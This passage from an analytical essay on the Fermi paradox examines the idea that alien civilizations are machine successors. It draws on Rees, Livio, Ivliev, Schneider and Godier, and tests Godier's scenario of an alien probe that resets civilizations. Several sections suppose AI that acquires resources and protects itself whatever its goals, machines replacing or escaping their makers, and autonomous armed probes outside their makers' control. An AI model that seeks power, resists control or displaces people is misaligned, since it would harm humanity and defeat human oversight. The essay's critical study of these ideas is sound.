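Garrett admits that a civilization's progress could level off, which would keep it detectable for longer, and that it might leave automatic beacons running for thousands of years. His model also works better for radio than for heat. A civilization can replace its transmitters with something we can't detect, but no known technology would let it use a star's worth of energy without giving off heat. Garrett recommends searching for waste heat and using AI to look for anomalies in large datasets.

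Martin Rees and Mario Livio think machines may not want to expand. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that natural selection won't shape machines as it shaped the biological species before them, so electronic civilizations could live for a billion years without being aggressive, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives". They suggest looking for Dyson spheres and for artifacts in the Solar System, and expect that any signal we pick up will be a by-product or even a malfunction of a machine beyond our understanding.

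Selection doesn't need biology, however. If some machines copy themselves more than others, they will become the most common. A civilization could prevent this by controlling all copying but, as with Tipler's probes, a single exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

Sergey Ivliev makes a similar objection in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He is an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, according to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Ivliev is responding to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argued that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about the empire but thinks a rational AI would still want backups, because a war or an accident could destroy a civilization that stayed in one place.

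Backups would also take little energy to send. Ivliev calculates that a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. Launching the probe would take more than that, and slowing it down at its destination would take more still, but a civilization with industry in space could easily supply the energy. The probe would cover 100 light-years in 10,000 years and could cross the Galaxy in about ten million. Ivliev expects AI to limit how much such probes copy themselves, since uncontrolled copying would be dangerous, and to keep them small and mostly dormant.

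Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilization within reach ever developed self-sustaining industry in space under AI control. That is the "filter" in his title, and he guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. But the expansion he describes would be quiet, so our not having seen it is weaker evidence that it never happened. A 10 kg object on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice, and he acknowledges that searches for artifacts remain underdeveloped. His case would be stronger if careful searches of the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a probe could survive for millions of years found nothing.

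For now, the evidence counts mainly against machines that use energy on a huge scale. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which used WISE to look for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. Machines that stayed small, cold or far away could exist without contradicting these searches, but machines would not necessarily stay that way.

### The danger of contact

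Susan Schneider warns that contact with alien AI may be more dangerous than contact with biological aliens. In her essay for the SETI Institute, she draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up all the matter on Earth to do it. A superintelligence would probably try to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help achieve almost any final goal.

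Schneider's doubts about machine consciousness add to the worry. She has suggested that a conscious AI might recognize that we have experiences too and value us for that reason, much as people care more about chimpanzees than about apples. An AI without experiences would not have that reason to spare us. Biological aliens could also be hostile, but would be more likely to know what it is like to suffer.

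Her warning applies mainly to sending messages, since looking for waste heat or old probes doesn't reveal that we are here (unless a probe is watching). Gilster told Godier that humanity should reach an international consensus before trying to attract attention. But staying quiet may not hide us from very old machines. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, so a civilization with good telescopes could have discovered life here long before we invented radio. If it had wanted to turn the planet into paper clips, it would have had plenty of time to do so. That is only weak reassurance, because we wouldn't be here if it had. Some machines might also ignore microbes but react to a possible rival, like the probe Godier has imagined that knocks civilizations back to the stone age.

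## Godier on AI as humanity's successor, 2017 to 2026

Godier described that probe to Paul Gilster in spring 2026, but he had been imagining successors to humanity for at least nine years. His novel *Supermind* came out in June 2017. According to its blurb, "the age of biological augmentation and post-humanity has dawned", and society is in upheaval as a result. A scientist named Greg Corbin plans to use a "living supercomputer" to simulate the universe so accurately that it will reveal humanity's past, present and future. Then his life collapses, and he faces a decision that will determine the fate of someone he loves.

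The people in that description become post-human by altering themselves, which is closer to merging than to replacement. The supercomputer is the scientist's tool, and there is no mention in the blurb of it taking over. A novel also isn't necessarily its author's forecast.

Godier returned to the idea of a computer that simulates a universe in his 2019 debate with Fraser Cain. Given infinite time, particles moving at random should eventually form a thinking being, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Universe Today quotes Godier's version, "a giant supercomputer appearing from nowhere" that decides the universe is dead and pointless and simulates another one. This computer isn't a successor to anyone, because nobody built it.

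### The singularity and the AI farm

Godier's essay on whether an inevitable AI singularity explains the Fermi paradox was online by May 2024. The website SFcrowsnest posted it with a description that seems to be the site's own, so Godier may have made these claims more or less strongly. *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?*, the SFcrowsnest post, defines the singularity as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself without help. Civilizations that reach it might leave their bodies behind and live as purely digital beings, "leaving no trace of their existence". The site presents this as one possible explanation among others and adds that the singularity may never happen.

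The weak point is the claim of "no trace", because digital beings would still run on computers that give off heat. Universe Today's account of the 2019 debate includes the objection that other species could foresee the same threats we do, and that some would presumably avoid them. Anyone testing the singularity as a complete answer to the paradox therefore has to assume it is "inevitable", whether or not they believe it.

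"Fermi Paradox: The AI Farm Hypothesis" was online by November 2024. The video listing that includes *where is everyone?* gives its length as 13 minutes 8 seconds but doesn't describe its argument. The title could mean that an AI farms civilizations, or that somebody farms planets to obtain the AI their inhabitants eventually build. Machines have already taken over in the first case but not necessarily in the second, so the title alone doesn't show how the essay relates to succession.

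In September 2025, Godier interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, about the danger of losing control of AI.

### "They blew past that"

Godier himself spoke about present-day AI in the Gilster interview on Event Horizon. He recalled the physicist Michio Kaku saying, close to 20 years earlier, that AIs didn't even have the intelligence of a cockroach. "They blew past that," Godier said, and he thinks they have passed birds as well. He is right about the speed of progress, but comparisons with animals are limited, since a model that can do a day's programming still can't build a nest.

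He was also struck that art and creativity were among the first things AI affected, because he said nobody had predicted that it could replace them. "I've got AI clones out there," he said, meaning imitations of his work as a content creator, and added that "you just can't stop it now". He thought most people who make such content don't care whether the information in it is correct.

Dick and Shostak expect machines to take over because they will think better than we do. But the clones can succeed without being better than Godier's videos, as long as they are cheap and attract enough viewers. Losing an audience to imitations is far less serious than losing a civilization, but it shows that machines can displace people without surpassing them. An argument based on superior intelligence doesn't account for that.

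Gilster had similar worries. He mentioned AI-written books on Amazon, people passing off other artists' music as their own, and AI weapons. He said our tools are in some ways "beginning to surpass us". He uses several AIs for research and checks their answers against each other, but he doesn't let them write for him. Both men also saw benefits for science. Gilster said that nobody has examined most of the data we hold on the stars, and that AI could find the anomalies in it. Godier added that particle accelerators throw away most of their data because people couldn't look through it all.

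### The reset probe

Earlier in the conversation, Godier had suggested that the first message from an alien probe might be an electromagnetic pulse, a burst strong enough to burn out electronics and power grids. It would knock us back to the stone age because the probe "doesn't want your artificial generalized intelligence getting out of that planet". He and Gilster then developed this into a scenario in which the first civilization in the Galaxy sends out such probes to hold back every later one, and we see no aliens because "nobody except one" gets far enough. They agreed that this was another of the 140 explanations, and Godier went straight on to his own guess, that intelligence is very rare.

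A related idea had come up in 2019. Universe Today's account mentions that the first species in the Galaxy, or the "berserker" probes it left behind, might destroy later ones. Gilster described berserkers as machines that try to annihilate biological life. Godier's probe would spare biological life and try to stop the machines that might succeed it.

A single enforcer doesn't need anyone's agreement, which gives the scenario an advantage over the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens are deliberately hiding from us (discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?*, 2024). Centauri Dreams (2026) notes that one sender is also enough to cover the Galaxy. If the number of probes kept doubling, one probe would become more than a hundred billion after 37 doublings, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy.

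The enforcer would need a head start, however. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Michael Hart calculated that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, with an upper limit of two million. If civilizations arise at random and at a steady rate, the chance that the second appears more than *t* years after the first is:

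$$P = e^{-t/g}$$

Here *g* is the average gap between new civilizations. Over ten billion years, the chances are as follows:

| Civilizations that ever arise | Average gap | Chance of a 650,000-year head start | Chance of a two-million-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million years | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 million years | 94% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 1 million years | 52% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.2% | practically zero |

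These figures are a little too pessimistic, because a rival would spoil the plan only if it spread before the probes reached it. But at Garrett's optimistic rate of one new civilization per century, 6,500 to 20,000 rivals would appear while the probes were still on their way. The scenario therefore works best if between a hundred and ten thousand civilizations have ever arisen. If there were only a handful, we would hardly need the probes to explain the silence. The same is true if intelligence is very rare, as Godier believes.

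The probes would also have to act on their own. If their makers lived 5,000 light-years away, asking for instructions and getting a reply would take 10,000 years, while humanity went from its first radios to today's AI in about 130. Each probe would have to judge when a planet's AI had become too dangerous and have the power to wreck a civilization, so the enforcer would be stationing its own armed AI at every star to stop other civilizations' AI from spreading.

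The enforcer's makers might know how to keep AI under control for billions of years and could teach the rest of us instead of attacking. They would have a reason not to teach us if their real aim was to stay on top, which is how the conversation with Gilster describes it. The makers may also have lost control of the probes or died out, in which case the enforcer is itself a machine civilization. The scenario would then be about old machine successors preventing new ones.

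A pulse is also an odd weapon for this purpose. The pulse from a nuclear explosion 400 km up reaches only to the horizon, covering about 3% of the Earth's surface, so a probe using such explosions would need dozens of them. Even then, books would survive, as would many people who understood the technology. If a civilization took 500 years to return to the brink of general AI, and its species lasted a million years, the probe would have to reset it 2,000 times. A thousand such civilizations would need two million resets, and if one reset in a million failed, the chance that none failed would be only about 14%. Probes at neighbouring stars might catch an AI that escaped. Still, an enforcer that cared only about its own safety would do better to drop an asteroid on a species before it invented radio.

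No pulse has arrived so far, although AI has kept improving. How much this counts against the scenario depends on what would trigger the probe. Someone who initially gave the scenario a 1% chance and thinks AI has already passed half of the plausible triggers should lower their estimate to about 0.5%.

In Godier's scenario, a probe interferes when AI gets off the planet. If that means industry in space that AI can run without help from Earth, Ivliev's guess would put it 50 to 200 years away, and our survival until then would be little evidence about whether such probes exist. But a careful probe would act earlier, because AI is improving so fast that waiting until AI was about to leave might be too late. Each year of progress without interference therefore rules out more of the cautious probes, leaving either careless ones or none.

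### Four human futures

In June 2026, Godier released the essay "Is Transhumanism the Great Filter?" Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their natural limits. A machine-made summary of the video, which may not match Godier's wording or emphasis, lists four futures:

- AI keeps escalating.
- People fuse with machines.
- People reject the technology.
- People engineer themselves into separate subspecies.

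According to the summary, the essay treats AI as a tipping point, fusion as something humanity could survive, and engineered subspecies as the most alarming of the four.

If the summary is accurate, Godier either considers some outcome worse than replacement by AI or doesn't expect escalating AI to lead to replacement. A tipping point, after which a change is hard to reverse, could lead to any of the other three futures. People might fuse with machines to keep up with AI, ban it out of fear, or redesign their children to compete with it. If fusion is survivable, people who have become largely machine still count as survivors. On that view, whether any of us carry on in our successors matters more than what they are made of.

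It is less clear why subspecies should be worse than AI. They might want the same land and status as everyone else, and they could inherit the aggression that Gilster, in the interview, attributed to evolution. An AI wouldn't inherit that, although Schneider argues that a superintelligence would probably try to acquire resources whatever its goals were. But engineered humans would still have something like human minds and weaknesses, so ordinary people could bargain with them and might be able to resist them. A hostile superintelligence would be much harder to stop, so escalating AI seems more likely to kill everyone.

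The order changes again if the futures are ranked by how well they explain why we see no aliens. Escalating AI and fusion can both end in a machine civilization, which might be easier to detect than the species that built it. Subspecies would leave intelligent beings behind unless they wiped each other out. Rejection explains the silence most directly, because a species that gives up advanced technology stops sending signals, and nobody has to die. But every species would have to make that choice and stick to it.

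### Inevitable, desirable or dangerous?

Dick's Intelligence Principle implies that succession is almost inevitable for any culture that lasts long enough. Shostak is about as confident. In March 2026 he told the Fiction Science podcast that he guesses aliens will be machines "because that's what we're doing" (Cosmic Log, 2026). He wouldn't be surprised if first contact were between their AI and ours. Schneider also expects machine aliens, but she is the most worried of the three about how they might treat us.

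Godier commits himself to less. He uses the word "inevitable" in the title of an essay, but the title is a question. He never presents succession as desirable in the Gilster interview. The closest he comes elsewhere is his reported view that fusion is survivable, which does not amount to recommending it. He discusses danger more often, though the machines are not always its source. In the reset scenario, aliens attack because of what our AI might do, although it has done nothing wrong.

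Of Dick, Shostak and Schneider, only Shostak has a known Event Horizon interview. Neither Godier nor Gilster mentioned any of the three in their conversation, even when Gilster brought up non-biological cultures. As Centauri Dreams notes, science fiction has long explored advanced machine intelligence, so a science fiction author could easily have arrived at these ideas without reading Dick, Shostak or Schneider.
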